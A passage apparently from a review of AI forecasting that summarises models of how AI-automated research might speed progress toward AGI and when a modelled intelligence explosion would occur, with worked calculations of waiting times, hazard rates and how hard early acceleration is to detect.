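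Faster research in one area may also do little to bring AGI closer. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computation, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient reduces the total computation by 45%, and no improvement to it can reduce the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs need. Faster progress in the narrow skills alone would raise the hazard for a milestone such as the Automated Coder much more than for AGI. In a 2025 METR study that they cite, the median estimate of the chance that the growth of effective computation would triple by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

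### The date of an intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model the waiting time for a singularity, assuming that AI already does all AI research. Improvements arrive at random, at a rate proportional to capability raised to a power ε. If the feedback is strong enough (ε above zero), the average waits between improvements shrink so fast that infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time. The model's date is the end of that infinite series, which no real system could reach.

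In their example ε is 0.39, each improvement doubles capability, and the first takes 4.5 months on average. Each later wait averages 76% of the one before, so the expected total is

4.5 × (1 + 0.763 + 0.763² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19 months.

The total time is a sum of exponential waits, each with a higher rate than the last, and it has a 90% chance of falling between about 10 and 32 months. For someone who can't see the improvements, the hazard rises from zero and levels off at 22% a month, which is the rate of the first improvement. It levels off there because a very long total most likely means that the first improvement was slow. Someone who can see the improvements would raise their estimate of the hazard after each one, without limit.

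These figures treat ε as known. Without the random waits, the total wait would be 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate, so it would exceed t only if ε were below 1/(gt). If the prior density of ε is positive at zero, the probability of a wait longer than t shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The wait then has the same long tail as a Lomax distribution of shape 1, and its mean is infinite even if an explosion is certain. Using a prior based on a published range for the strength of the feedback, Li and colleagues find a 26% chance that the feedback is too weak for an explosion. If it is strong enough, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years.

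If each improvement comes into use only after a fixed delay, growth never becomes infinite. With a three-month delay and the same feedback, growth still becomes extremely fast, but no date stands out, so a forecaster has to choose a level of capability and estimate when AI will reach it.

Early acceleration would also be hard to recognise. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens, knows the starting rate, and has to distinguish steady growth from an explosion of known strength. By their approximate formula, an observer who accepts a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other needs to see about eight doublings, and by then the expected time left is about two months.
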